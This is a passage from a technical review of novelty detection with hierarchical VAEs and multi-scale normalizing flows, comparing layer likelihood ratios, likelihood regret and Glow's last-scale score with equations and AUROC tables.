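For their main tests, Havtorn and colleagues used a plain bottom-up hierarchical VAE, which they call HVAE, with direct connections that skip over a layer. The grey-scale version has three latent layers, with 1,568, 16 and 8 coordinates. The colour version has four layers according to the paper's main text but three according to its appendix. They trained each model on one dataset and compared equal numbers of test images from that dataset and from the novel one. As a check, they compared training images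 with test images from the same dataset, and the scores did not distinguish the two sets.

| Score | Model | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | HVAE | 26.8 | 8.3 |
| $\mathcal{L}^{>1}$ | HVAE | 59.3 | 9.7 |
| $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ | HVAE | 71.2 | 69.3 |
| $LLR^{>1}$, one sample | HVAE | 96.4 | |
| $LLR^{>1}$, 250 samples | HVAE | 98.4 | |
| $LLR^{>2}$ | HVAE | | 81.1 |
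| $LLR^{>2}$ | BIVA | | 89.1 |
| Likelihood regret | VAE | 98.8 | 87.5 |

(For $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ on Fashion-MNIST, the main results give 53.3 and the appendix 71.2. The other two measures in that row agree, and the text calls $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ the best of the bounds, so 53.3 is probably a misprint.)

On the grey-scale pair, switching from the bound to the ratio improves detection far more than changing $k$. At $k = 1$, the upper-layer bound is barely better than chance, while the ratio ranks a digit above a garment 96% of the time. Importance weighting with 250 samples removes more than half of the remaining errors. This improvement is consistent with the analysis above, in which the encoder's error on unfamiliar images lowers their scores.

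The ratio also improves detection on the colour pair, but by less, from 69.3 to 81.1 for the HVAE. At the threshold that catches 80 per cent of the house numbers, the HVAE wrongly flags 39 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and BIVA 17 per cent. BIVA is also the better density model, and Havtorn's group suggest that larger models with better likelihoods may do better still. Two models are little evidence for a trend, especially as they also differ in inference scheme and number of layers.

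"Upper layers" is also a loose description of what the BIVA result uses. With $k = 2$, the encoder still supplies eight of the ten layers, including $z_3$, which is a 16 × 16 grid. The paper gives two different figures for the number of channels in $z_3$, but even the smaller figure, six, makes 1,536 coordinates, half the number of pixel values in the image. A grid of that size can record a good deal about where things are and what colour they are.

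### Likelihood regret as a comparison

The closest competitor in the table, likelihood regret, also compares two bounds for the same image, but it needs no hierarchy. Xiao and colleagues start with an ordinary trained VAE with a single latent vector and compute its bound for the image. They then hold the decoder fixed, refit the encoder to this one image by gradient steps, and compute the bound again. The *likelihood regret* is the improvement:

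$$LR(x) = \mathcal{L}(x; \theta, \hat{\phi}_x) - \mathcal{L}(x; \theta, \phi),$$

where $\phi$ are the encoder's trained parameters and $\hat{\phi}_x$ the refitted ones. For a familiar image, the trained encoder should already be close to the best available, so refitting gains little. For an unfamiliar one it may gain a lot.

Holding the decoder fixed is essential. When Xiao's group refitted the decoder as well, the AUROC fell from 98.8 to 12.4 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 87.5 to 19.5 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A refitted decoder can overfit to any single image, novel or not.

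The two scores have a similar form. Both bounds in the regret estimate the same $\log p(x)$, so it cancels here too:

$$LR(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\phi}(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\hat{\phi}_x}(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

Likelihood regret adds the encoder's error, which the layer likelihood ratio subtracts. A large error counts as evidence of novelty in the regret score, but in the layer ratio it is a nuisance that importance weighting removes. The regret score does not depend on any claim about what the upper layers represent, yet it does about as well on these two pairs. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence that high-level content is responsible.

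The margin between the methods is too small to rank them, and the figures come from different papers and different networks. BIVA beats likelihood regret by 1.6 points on the colour pair, while the HVAE trails it by 6.4. On the grey-scale pair, regret leads by 0.4. Xiao and colleagues also ran harder colour tests with their CIFAR-10 model, which scored 69.1 against LSUN scenes and 71.4 against CelebA faces. They attribute these scores to the similar texture of the photographs. Havtorn's group tested its CIFAR-10 models on only one novel dataset, SVHN.

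Havtorn and colleagues restrict their main comparison to methods that assume nothing about the novel images. Among these, WAIC, a score based on how five separately trained models differ in their likelihoods, has the best result on SVHN. It reached 100 per cent with Glow models, well above the layer ratio's 89.1, but only 62.8 with PixelCNN models. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the two WAIC ensembles in the comparison scored 76.6 and 22.1. The layer ratio does well on both pairs and needs one trained model instead of five. One method that does use prior knowledge corrects the likelihood for how well a standard compressor shrinks the image. Havtorn's group ran it on their own colour HVAE, and it scored 83.3, slightly more than the layer ratio's 81.1 on the same type of model.

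### Size and computing cost

These models are small by current standards. *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior* (2023) reports that the Fashion-MNIST HVAE has 3.4 million parameters. Training on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, took about two days for an HVAE and a week for the ten-layer BIVA.

To score an image at every level of an $L$-layer model, Havtorn and colleagues need $L - 1$ passes through the encoder and decoder. The computation in each pass grows with the number of pixels and layers, so the total grows roughly with the square of the depth. Importance weighting adds more computation, since 250 samples require 250 evaluations of the decoder. All of these computations can run on large batches of images at once.

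Likelihood regret refits an encoder for each image. Xiao and colleagues report that this takes less than 0.3 seconds per image with their small VAE, about as long as their importance-weighted estimate of the likelihood. Havtorn's group object that refitting the large encoders of deep hierarchical models takes a lot of computation, and that images cannot be processed in batches because each needs its own optimisation. This objection matters most when a system must screen a continuous stream of images with a deep model.

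The layer ratio also requires an architecture with a conditional prior from which to sample the lower layers. *Learning Hierarchical Features* uses a different kind of hierarchy, to which the ratio is hard to apply directly, so the paper scores with an unnormalised log-posterior instead. It reports an AUROC of 89.7 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, compared with 98.4 for the HVAE with the layer ratio.

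### Novelty in the low-level statistics

In their abstract, Havtorn and colleagues describe a score that "requires data to be in-distribution across all feature-levels". They are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they write that all the scores under study assume that novel data differ from the training data in high-level features, and that the scores "would likely fail" if the difference lay in low-level statistics instead.

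This is because the ratio measures only the difference between the ELBO and the upper-layer bound. If the model cannot reproduce an image's texture even when the encoder supplies every latent variable, the reconstruction is poor in both bounds. The difference between them may then be no larger than for a familiar image, even though plain likelihood would flag the image.

Replacing the likelihood with the ratio somewhat weakens detection of the kinds of novelty that likelihood already catches, though the losses in the paper's additional results are small. For an HVAE trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, the direction in which likelihood works, the ELBO scores 99.2 and $LLR^{>1}$ scores 93.9. Photographs of animals and vehicles have more detail than house numbers, so their ELBO is low, and the subtraction removes part of that evidence. The same happens with a Fashion-MNIST model tested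 on colour-inverted SmallNORB pictures of toys, where the ELBO scores 96.5 and the best ratio scores 94.1. On most of the other grey-scale datasets, the ratio matches or beats the ELBO, sometimes by a wide margin. For a Fashion-MNIST model tested on cursive Japanese characters, it raises the score from 69.0 to 97.4.

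## Scoring with the final scale of a multi-scale flow

A VAE can only bound its log-likelihood, so Havtorn and colleagues built their score from the gap between two bounds. A flow computes its log-likelihood exactly, and a multi-scale flow does so as a sum with one term per scale. Schirrmeister and colleagues use only the last scale's term as their score, which requires one pass through one trained network and no sampling.

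### The last scale of Glow

After the first scale, the three-scale Glow sets aside half of an image's 3,072 values as $z_1$ and passes on the other half as $h_1$. The middle scale sets aside 768 more as $z_2$ and passes on the remaining 768 as $h_2$. The last scale turns $h_2$ into $z_3$, a 4 × 4 grid with 48 channels.

Each scale has 32 steps. Each step rescales every channel (actnorm), mixes the channels at each position with one fixed matrix (a 1 × 1 convolution), and then applies an affine coupling layer.

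The last scale's contribution to the log-likelihood is

$$c_3(x) = \log p(z_3) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial z_3}{\partial h_2}\right|.$$

The contributions of the first two scales, $c_1$ and $c_2$, also consist of a latent log-density and a log-determinant, but each log-determinant covers everything its scale outputs, including the values it passes on. So $c_2$ depends on both how probable $z_2$ is and how much the middle scale stretched $h_2$.

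Part of the volume change in $c_3$ is the same for every image, because actnorm and the 1 × 1 convolutions multiply by fixed weights. Only the coupling layers scale by an amount that varies with the image. If $s_j$ is the vector of log-scales in the $j$-th coupling layer of the last scale, then

$$c_3(x) = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\|z_3\|^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{32}\sum_k s_{j,k}(x).$$

An image therefore looks novel if $z_3$ lies far from the origin or if the last scale's coupling layers squeeze the features around it.

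### The density of the features entering the last scale

Run backwards, the last scale turns Gaussian noise into samples of $h_2$. It is a complete flow in its own right, with $h_2$ as its data, and the change-of-variables formula for that smaller flow is exactly the definition of $c_3$:

$$c_3(x) = \log p_\theta\big(h_2(x)\big).$$

The score is therefore the model's exact log-density of the 768 features that reach the last scale. By the same argument, $c_2 + c_3$ is the log-density of the 1,536 features in $h_1$.

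Many versions of Glow give the early variables a prior that depends on later ones, such as $z_1 \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f(z_2), g(z_2)^2\big)$, where $f$ and $g$ are small neural networks. Schirrmeister and colleagues use a standard Gaussian everywhere instead. They did this for ease of implementation, and they argue that it does not fundamentally change what the network can express. If $z_1$ has the conditional distribution above, then

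$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - f(z_2)}{g(z_2)}$$

is standard Gaussian and independent of $z_2$. An affine coupling layer can learn this subtraction and division, so the network can remove the dependence before it sets $z_1$ aside. Their Glow reaches 3.40 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 when trained from scratch, and the public implementation with the conditional prior reaches 3.39. With either prior, $c_3$ remains the density of $h_2$.

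The design of the flow partly determines what ends up in $h_2$. Glow splits the channels evenly at each scale, regardless of what each contributes. Das, Abbeel and Spanos (2019), in *Likelihood Contribution Based Multi-Scale Architecture for Generative Flows*, proposed a different split for RealNVP. They first train a flow that sets nothing aside and record how much each variable adds to the log-determinant. They then build the multi-scale version so that, within each small neighbourhood, the variables that add most pass through more layers. They aimed for better likelihoods and samples rather than novelty detection, but a last-scale score from their model would be the density of different features.

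### Detection results at each scale

Schirrmeister's group computed every term separately for Glows trained on CIFAR-10 without the outlier loss. The AUROC values in the table are averages over three training runs.

| Part of the log-likelihood | Values set aside | Against SVHN | Against LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, $c_1 + c_2 + c_3$ | 3,072 | 8.8 | 69.3 |
| $c_1$ (16 × 16 grid) | 1,536 | 7.0 | 70.3 |
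| $c_2$ (8 × 8 grid) | 768 | 13.5 | 56.5 |
| $c_3$ (4 × 4 grid) | 768 | 92.9 | 82.8 |

Scoring with the last scale turns a badly reversed ranking on house numbers into a good one. It adds 13.5 points on LSUN's rooms and outdoor scenes, where the full likelihood already works moderately well. The gain is smaller against CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the training set.

The whole improvement in the score comes at the last scale. The middle scale performs almost as badly as the first against SVHN and worse than the first against LSUN. If the scales progressed gradually from texture to content, the score should improve at each one. The number of dimensions cannot explain the gap between the last two scales, because $z_2$ and $z_3$ have the same number of values. Schirrmeister's group attribute the gap to global, object-specific features in $z_3$, and support this by swapping latent variables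 between images.

They also found that full likelihoods from two Glows trained on different datasets have a mean rank correlation of 0.99, while the models' $c_3$ values have a mean correlation of only 0.26. This is consistent with the last scale having learned something specific to its training data. However, the correlation could also be low because each network scales its upper features arbitrarily, so it is weak evidence about what the last scale has learned.

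The images that score as most familiar under $c_3$ are equally hard to interpret. The group used a CIFAR-10 model to score 120,000 images from Tiny Images and inspected the top twelve. Those with the highest full likelihood were images of one constant colour, while those ranked highest by $c_3$ were more varied but had no obvious theme. The group concluded only that $c_3$ seems slightly less affected by the general preference for smooth images.

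Schirrmeister's group recommend $c_3$ especially when no broad image collection is available to serve as a reference. However, to save time, they fine-tuned the models in the table from a Glow already trained on Tiny Images, a very broad collection of photographs. Their published comparison of fine-tuning with training from scratch uses the reference-model ratio, so it does not show how much this pretraining helps $c_3$.

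### Brain scans

A medical test used BRATS, a public collection of brain scans. An MRI scanner can record the same brain in several modalities, which differ in how bright each kind of tissue appears. The group trained the flow on one modality and treated the other three as novel. The full likelihood scored 53.3 and $c_3$ scored 59.2.

The last-scale score was 59.2, which is little better than guessing for someone who wants to catch a wrongly configured scanner. The researchers had expected a weak result because all the images show the same kind of object. Their reference-model ratio did better, at 68.3 with Tiny Images as the broader class.

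### The objection from coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a problem for any score that is a density value, even when the model is perfect. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, an invertible change of representation should not affect whether an object is judged an anomaly, because it preserves all the information about the object. Densities violate this principle because a change of coordinates lowers them where it spreads points apart and raises them where it pushes points together.

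They illustrate the problem with a picture made of 15,625 random pixels. Almost all are near-black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. Most viewers would call the white pixels anomalous. But the white pixels all fall in a tiny range of colours and the black ones spread over a range a thousand times larger, so the two groups have the same density. A density threshold flags only the grey pixels, which are hard to see. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but the densities match only if it is 1/1001.)

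Their first proposition generalises this. Take any strictly positive density $p$ on a convex space, and any continuous function $s$ that stays above some positive number. There is an invertible change of coordinates after which every point $x$ has density exactly $s(x)$. The construction leaves all coordinates alone except the last, which it replaces by

$$\int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

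This stretches space by a factor of $p/s$ at each point, so the density changes from $p$ to $p/(p/s) = s$. One can therefore produce any ranking of familiar and unfamiliar inputs without changing the information in the data.

For pixel densities, the threat is somewhat theoretical, since nobody designs an image format to mislead a detector. It is more serious for $c_3$, because the network itself determines the coordinates of $h_2$. Suppose an invertible map $g$ is added at the end of the middle scale and its inverse at the start of the last. The two cancel, so each image keeps the same $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$ and likelihood, but its volume term moves from one scale to the other:

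$$c_2' = c_2 + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial h_2}\right|, \qquad c_3' = c_3 - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial h_2}\right|.$$

Maximum-likelihood training does not favour either network, although they may rank images very differently by $c_3$. Even small distortions matter. If $g$ stretches the region around one image by 1 per cent in all 768 directions, that image's $c_3$ drops by 768 × ln 1.01, or about 7.6 nats.

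This suggests another possible reason for the jump from 13.5 to 92.9 between the last two rows of the table. If the middle scale stretches the features of house numbers more than those of animals and vehicles, it raises $c_2$ and lowers $c_3$ for house numbers. That would help produce the jump regardless of what the features depict.

A decomposition that Kim and Yoon take from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem helps to locate the problem. They apply it to whole images, but it holds for any density. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of $h_2$ for familiar and novel images, and let $H$ denote entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Then

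$$\mathbb{E}_P[c_3] - \mathbb{E}_Q[c_3] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

A change of coordinates alters the entropies but not the two divergences, so a last-scale score can fail for the same reason as the full likelihood. If the upper features vary much less in the novel images than in the training images, the entropy difference can outweigh the divergence and reverse the order of the average scores.

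Scoring by $\log p(z_3)$ alone, without the volume term, does not avoid the objection, even though $z_3$ follows a standard Gaussian by design. Le Lan and Dinh's second proposition shows that in two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. For a Gaussian, such a map can rotate a small region so that a point near the centre and one further out trade places. Le Lan and Dinh add that the problem remains even if a representation contains only relevant information and has a separate axis for each meaningful variable.

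### Replies to the objection

One could reply that these results rule out a guarantee but do not imply that the score will fail. A trained Glow is far from an arbitrary invertible map. Kirichenko and colleagues argued, for pixel densities, that the architecture determines what maximum likelihood leaves open. Glow's architecture and training may reliably produce upper coordinates in which unfamiliar objects have low density, and the result of 92.9 against SVHN suggests that they sometimes do. On this view, however, only such tests support using $c_3$ as a novelty score, and the fact that it is an exact density, unlike the VAE's bounds, is no additional reason to trust it.

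A better reply is to change the score so that coordinates no longer matter. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a ratio of two densities is the same in every coordinate system, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. To apply this to the last scale, both densities must refer to the same features. One could train a Glow on a broad collection of images, freeze its first two scales, and fine-tune only the last scale on the training data. The two models then share $h_2$, $c_1$ and $c_2$, so the difference between their log-likelihoods is

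$$c_3^{\text{in}}(x) - c_3^{\text{broad}}(x) = \log\frac{p_{\text{in}}(h_2)}{p_{\text{broad}}(h_2)},$$

and stretching $h_2$ has no effect on it. Schirrmeister's group tried this arrangement in preliminary experiments and called it promising, but gave no figures.

The repair makes the method somewhat less simple because it requires a second set of images. Choosing that set also means guessing what novel images will look like. Le Lan and Dinh see this as an advantage because it makes explicit an assumption that is implicit in a plain density score.

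### Comparison with the layer likelihood ratio

The final-scale score $c_3$ and the VAE's layer likelihood ratio both rely on upper levels, but $c_3$ measures how probable the upper features are, while the layer ratio measures how badly the upper variables predict the rest of the image. The closest VAE counterpart to $c_3$ is the divergence between the encoder's distribution for the upper variables and their prior. Subtracting the upper-layer bound from the ELBO cancels this term.

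The final-scale score and the layer ratio should therefore respond to different kinds of image. If an image has a very unusual combination of upper features but its details follow from them in the usual way, it gets a low $c_3$ and looks novel, while its layer ratio stays ordinary. If the upper features are common but the fine detail does not fit them, the layer ratio rises. In the flow, this mismatch affects $c_1$ or $c_2$, which the final-scale score leaves out.

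The layer ratio also avoids the objection about coordinates. Changing the coordinates of the upper or lower latent variables changes the prior and the encoder's distribution by the same factor, and changing the pixel coordinates shifts both bounds equally. The ratio does depend on which information the model stores above the cut and which below, a problem it shares with $c_3$.

Against SVHN, the 92.9 for $c_3$ is higher than the 89.1 that Havtorn and colleagues obtained with BIVA and the 81.1 from their simpler VAE. The comparison is not fair, because Glow was first trained on Tiny Images and their models were not. However, scoring with the flow takes much less computation. Its score is part of a sum that it already computes, while the layer ratio requires extra passes and, for its best results, hundreds of samples per image.

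### Flows with fixed coarse levels

Glow's last scale works on a 4 × 4 grid, but $h_2$ is not a 4 × 4 thumbnail of the image. Some later flows do use thumbnails. *Wavelet Flow* (2020), for example, uses a predefined wavelet transform to split an image into a coarse version and several layers of detail. A separate flow models each layer of detail given the next coarser image, which yields a density for the image at each resolution.

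Voleti, Oberman and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows*, built a similar model whose flows are differential equations that a neural network defines. They average each 2 × 2 block of pixels to get the next coarser image, and keep three numbers per block and colour channel that record what the average leaves out. Their transformation preserves volume, so with three resolutions the log-likelihood is simply

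$$\log p(x) = \log p(x_3) + \log p(y_2|x_3) + \log p(y_1|x_2),$$

where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 versions of a CIFAR-10 image and $y_1$ and $y_2$ hold the missing detail. The coarse term $\log p(x_3)$ is an obvious counterpart to $c_3$. Training cannot stretch its coordinates, because every model uses the same averages. On the other hand, an 8 × 8 thumbnail mostly records colour and layout, so there is less reason to expect it to represent objects.

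Voleti and colleagues tested novelty detection but did not score any level on its own. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the full likelihood's AUROC against SVHN was 7 with one resolution, 6 with two and 5 with three. Against Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it was 48, 46 and 46. Adding resolutions to the model therefore does not fix the likelihood as long as the fine levels remain in the sum. A second score, which corrects the full likelihood for how well a compressor shrinks the image, reached 16, 25 and 25 against SVHN and 60, 66 and 66 against Tiny ImageNet. They also shuffled patches of the test images. When the patches were large, the likelihood was almost the same as for intact images, although the objects no longer made sense.

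In *Multiscale Flow for Robust and Optimal Cosmological Analysis*, Dai and Seljak (2023) tested the levels of a wavelet-based flow separately. They trained the flow on simulated maps of how dark matter alone bends light from distant galaxies, then tested it on maps that also included the effects of ordinary matter, such as gas and stars, which mainly alter small scales. The flow split each 512 × 512 map into a 64 × 64 coarse version and three levels of detail.

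The coarse term could not distinguish the two kinds of map, but the three detail terms together reached 84 per cent. This is the reverse of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN case, and it confirms that a score from the coarsest level alone can completely miss a change in fine structure.

However, Dai and Seljak made the coarse level useful. Their flow gives the density of a map for any assumed values of the cosmological parameters. They fitted the parameters once to the entire map and once to the coarse version alone, then measured how much worse the first set of values fitted the coarse version than the second did. This score reached 80 per cent, because the altered detail had pulled the overall estimate away from the values that best fitted the coarse map. Both this score and the layer likelihood ratio detect disagreement between levels, but only this score requires training maps with known parameters.

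### More recent flows

*MSFlow* (2023) applies flows to feature maps from three stages of a separate network instead of to pixels. It runs a flow on each map and exchanges information between them through a further flow. The image's score is the mean of the highest values in an anomaly map that combines all three scales, so the method does not rely on the coarsest scale alone.

The flows that revived the field in 2025 have no obvious equivalent of $c_3$. TarFlow divides an image into patches and transforms each patch given the preceding ones, using a stack of transformer blocks that alternate in direction, according to *Image Generation Models*. *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) reports that its successor, STARFlow, puts most of its capacity into one deep block and adds a few shallow blocks to refine spatial detail. Neither sets variables aside at successive resolutions, so a last-scale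 score would require a new definition of "last scale", and no one appears to have published one.

Recent comparisons tend to omit the final-scale score, even when they test multi-scale flows. Kim and Yoon trained two such models on CIFAR-10, a Glow and a residual flow with three scales. The full likelihood scored 8.1 and 2.6 against SVHN, respectively. They compared their own method with six other likelihood-based scores, none of which is computed from a single scale.

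## Training and sizing the upper layers so that they carry more information

The layer likelihood ratio works only if the upper layers of a hierarchical VAE store information about the image, and ordinary training does not ensure this. In their 2022 paper on an adaptive likelihood ratio, Li and colleagues accept the ratio as the right kind of score but argue that the upper layers often contain too little information for it to work. They changed the training loss so that the upper layers have to describe the image, and changed the score so that it doesn't require choosing a level $k$. Williamson and colleagues changed the sizes of the layers and kept the usual loss and score.

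### Posterior collapse

In *posterior collapse*, the encoder's distribution $q(z_{>k}|x)$ becomes the same as the prior for every image, so a sample from it carries no information about the image. Upper layers are especially prone to this because the layers below them are closer to the pixels and can often reconstruct the image without them.

The divergence term of the ELBO creates the pressure towards collapse. Let $q(z_{>k})$ be the distribution of the upper variables over the whole training set, that is, the average of $q(z_{>k}|x)$ over images. The log-ratio inside the divergence splits in two:

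$$\log\frac{q(z_{>k}|x)}{p(z_{>k})} = \log\frac{q(z_{>k}|x)}{q(z_{>k})} + \log\frac{q(z_{>k})}{p(z_{>k})}.$$

Averaging over images and samples gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{>k}|x)\,\|\,p(z_{>k})\big)\Big] = I_q(x, z_{>k}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{>k})\,\|\,p(z_{>k})\big).$$

The first term is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the upper variables reveal about the image. The second is the mismatch between the prior and the latent codes of the training set as a whole. A good generative model needs a small mismatch because it draws from the prior to make new images, but training penalises the sum of the two terms. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) makes the same split for ordinary VAEs and notes that the optimiser does not treat the two terms separately, so it may reduce the mutual information instead of the mismatch.

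Maximising the ELBO can increase mutual information, because the reconstruction term favours any information that helps rebuild the image. Li's group conclude that the two goals are opposed, but this is too strong, since every VAE would then collapse completely. In a basic hierarchy, however, the decoder receives only $z_1$, so an upper variable can help only by making the variables below it easier to predict. If this raises the ELBO by less than the extra divergence lowers it, training removes the information from the upper variable.

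Researchers disagree about what causes posterior collapse. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) argues that the cause lies mainly in the model and the data. If the best-fitting model explains the data equally well whatever the value of $z$, even the exact posterior equals the prior, so a better encoder cannot help. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) proves that learning the encoder's variance contributes to collapse in a linear VAE with two latent levels. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) derives a threshold for collapse, which a designer could use to choose the decoder's noise level from the covariance of the data. Demisse puts more weight on the dynamics of training. As the encoder's distribution for one coordinate widens towards the prior, the gradient from the reconstruction term can vanish faster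 than the gradient from the divergence term, and the coordinate then collapses.

If collapse is a property of the maximum-likelihood solution, a new loss can prevent it only by moving the model away from that solution, which makes it a worse density model. That is acceptable for novelty detection, because the density already ranked the images wrongly.

Demisse's own fix changes the sampling step. An encoder normally outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate and draws $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. Demisse instead draws $z = \mu + \sigma^{\lambda}\epsilon$ with $\lambda > 1$, which shrinks the noise when $\sigma$ is below one, but still uses $\sigma$ to compute the divergence. The decoder therefore gets a cleaner signal at the same penalty. On binarised MNIST, this cut the number of collapsed dimensions from 16 to 1.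 The reported improvements are in collapse and reconstruction, so they do not show that novelty detection would improve too.

Another of Demisse's experiments gives a reason not to judge latent variables by the quality of the density model. Two models with PixelCNN decoders reached almost the same bits per dimension, 3.518 and 3.494, although one devoted 6.2 times as much of its decoder's capacity to the latent code as the other.

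### Why collapse weakens the ratio

Li and colleagues trained a five-layer hierarchical VAE on Fashion-MNIST, then inferred only the layers above layer $k$ from an image and let the model sample the rest. With $k = 0$ or $k = 1$, the model reconstructed both clothes and MNIST digits accurately. With $k = 2$, it reconstructed the digits with shapes it had learned from clothing. With $k = 3$ or $k = 4$, it produced nearly the same pictures regardless of the input, and most of them resembled T-shirts.

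The layer ratio in effect compares the lower variables that the model predicts with those that the encoder infers. At $k = 2$, the model predicts lower variables typical of clothing but the encoder infers those of a digit, so the digit gets a high score. After collapse, the upper variables are a random draw from the prior, and the model predicts the details of both a shirt and a digit from the code of some unrelated garment. Both predictions are poor, so both images get high scores and the scores overlap.

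Collapse does not make the ratio completely uninformative. If $q(z_{>k}|x) = p(z_{>k})$, the upper-layer divergence is zero and the upper-layer bound becomes

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big],$$

the average log-probability that the decoder gives the image when all the latent variables are random. The ratio is the ELBO minus this average. It can still separate two datasets if one of them looks less like a random sample from the model, pixel by pixel. But none of that separation comes from the upper layers.

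### The informative loss

To fill the upper layers, Li's group train the model to reconstruct each image from every set of upper layers, not just from all layers together. The loss that they maximise is the average over training images of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\mathbb{E}_{p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k}|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

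The ordinary ELBO has only the $k = 0$ term. The added terms make the model rebuild the image from fewer and fewer inferred layers, down to $z_L$ alone at $k = L - 1$. Li and colleagues compare this to adding skip connections between the image and each layer, but the network stays the same. They say the loss works with either bottom-up or top-down inference.

The loss favours storing as much information as possible in the higher layers. With top-down inference, the encoder's inferred value of $z_j$ affects only the terms with $k < j$, which are $j$ of the $L$ terms. In a five-layer model, an inferred $z_1$ can therefore improve only one fifth of the reconstruction score, while an inferred $z_5$ can improve all of it. The divergence for each layer still counts in full, so information in the lowest layer incurs the same penalty as before for one fifth of the benefit.

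The loss also trains the detection score fairly directly, because its added terms are the same partial reconstructions that appear in the upper-layer bound, which the layer ratio subtracts from the ELBO. Improving these reconstructions lowers the ratio for familiar images, so detection improves as long as reconstructions of novel images improve less. This would happen whether the upper layers had learned kinds of garment or only typical outlines and shades, so a higher AUROC cannot show which they learned.

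Li's group attribute the wider gap between familiar and novel scores partly to better reconstructions of the novel images. This is puzzling, because a better reconstruction from the upper layers lowers an image's ratio and makes it look more familiar. Their earlier explanation, that digits score high because the model reconstructs them as clothing, fits the formula better.

### The adaptive ratio

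The layer ratio requires a choice of $k$, and Li and colleagues object to choosing it by looking at results on novel images, which an unsupervised detector should not have. Their *adaptive likelihood ratio* combines all levels:

$$LLR^{\text{ada}}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} w_k(x)\,\big(LLR^{>k}(x) - LLR^{>k-1}(x)\big), \qquad w_k(x) = \frac{\log p(x|z_{>k})}{\log p(x|z_{>k-1})}.$$

Each bracket is the increase in the ratio when the model samples one more layer instead of inferring it. The weight compares the image's log-likelihood after that step with its log-likelihood before. By convention, $w_0 = 1$ and $LLR^{>-1} = 0$. Since $LLR^{>0}$ is also zero, the sum effectively starts at $k = 1$.

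Here is a calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that a three-layer model gives an image a log-likelihood of −1000 when the encoder supplies all three layers, −1200 when it supplies the top two, and −3000 when it supplies only the top one. The weights are 1, then 1200/1000 = 1.2, then 3000/1200 = 2.5. If $LLR^{>1} = 150$ and $LLR^{>2} = 1900$, the score is

$$1.2 \times 150 + 2.5 \times (1900 - 150) = 180 + 4375 = 4555.$$

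Most of the score comes from the second step, where the reconstruction deteriorates sharply. Li's group intend the score to give more weight to levels where this happens.

If all the weights were 1, the increments would add up to $LLR^{>L-1}$, the ratio in which only the top layer is inferred. The adaptive score reweights this ratio, so the two should give similar results. The reweighting spreads scores out, but a wider gap between average scores does not by itself improve the AUROC, which depends only on how the images rank.

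The weights also depend on how easy an image is to encode. Suppose a second invented image has the same two ratios, 150 and 1900, but contains more fine detail, so its log-likelihoods are −6000, −6200 and −8000. It loses as much log-likelihood at each step as the first image did, but its weights are only 1.03 and 1.29, and its score is about 2,413, roughly half the first image's. The adaptive ratio therefore favours the detection of smooth novel images, such as house numbers, over detailed ones. This may partly explain why the adaptive ratio scored only 34.7 in a later paper, *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), with SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one.

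The formula also requires negative log-likelihoods to give sensible weights. Decoders that assign probabilities to discrete pixel values meet this requirement, but a decoder that outputs continuous densities can have positive log-likelihoods, which could make a weight negative or enormous.

### Results with the new loss and score

Li and colleagues tested three-layer and five-layer models on the two standard pairs of datasets. The table gives the AUROC values, and its last row shows the best results that Havtorn's group had reported.

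| Model and score | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, ELBO | 55.3 | 49.9 |
| Three layers, $LLR^{>1}$ | 97.5 | 68.4 |
| Three layers, $LLR^{>2}$ | 97.4 | 93.0 |
| Three layers, adaptive ratio | 97.0 | 92.6 |
| Five layers, adaptive ratio | 98.0 | 94.2 |
| Ordinary training, layer ratio | 98.4 | 89.1 |

The five-layer model gains 5.1 points on the colour pair and loses 0.4 on the grey-scale pair, where there was little room to improve. In the three-layer model, the adaptive ratio comes within half a point of the better level on both pairs but does not beat it on either, so its advantage is avoiding a bad choice of level, such as $LLR^{>1}$ on SVHN.

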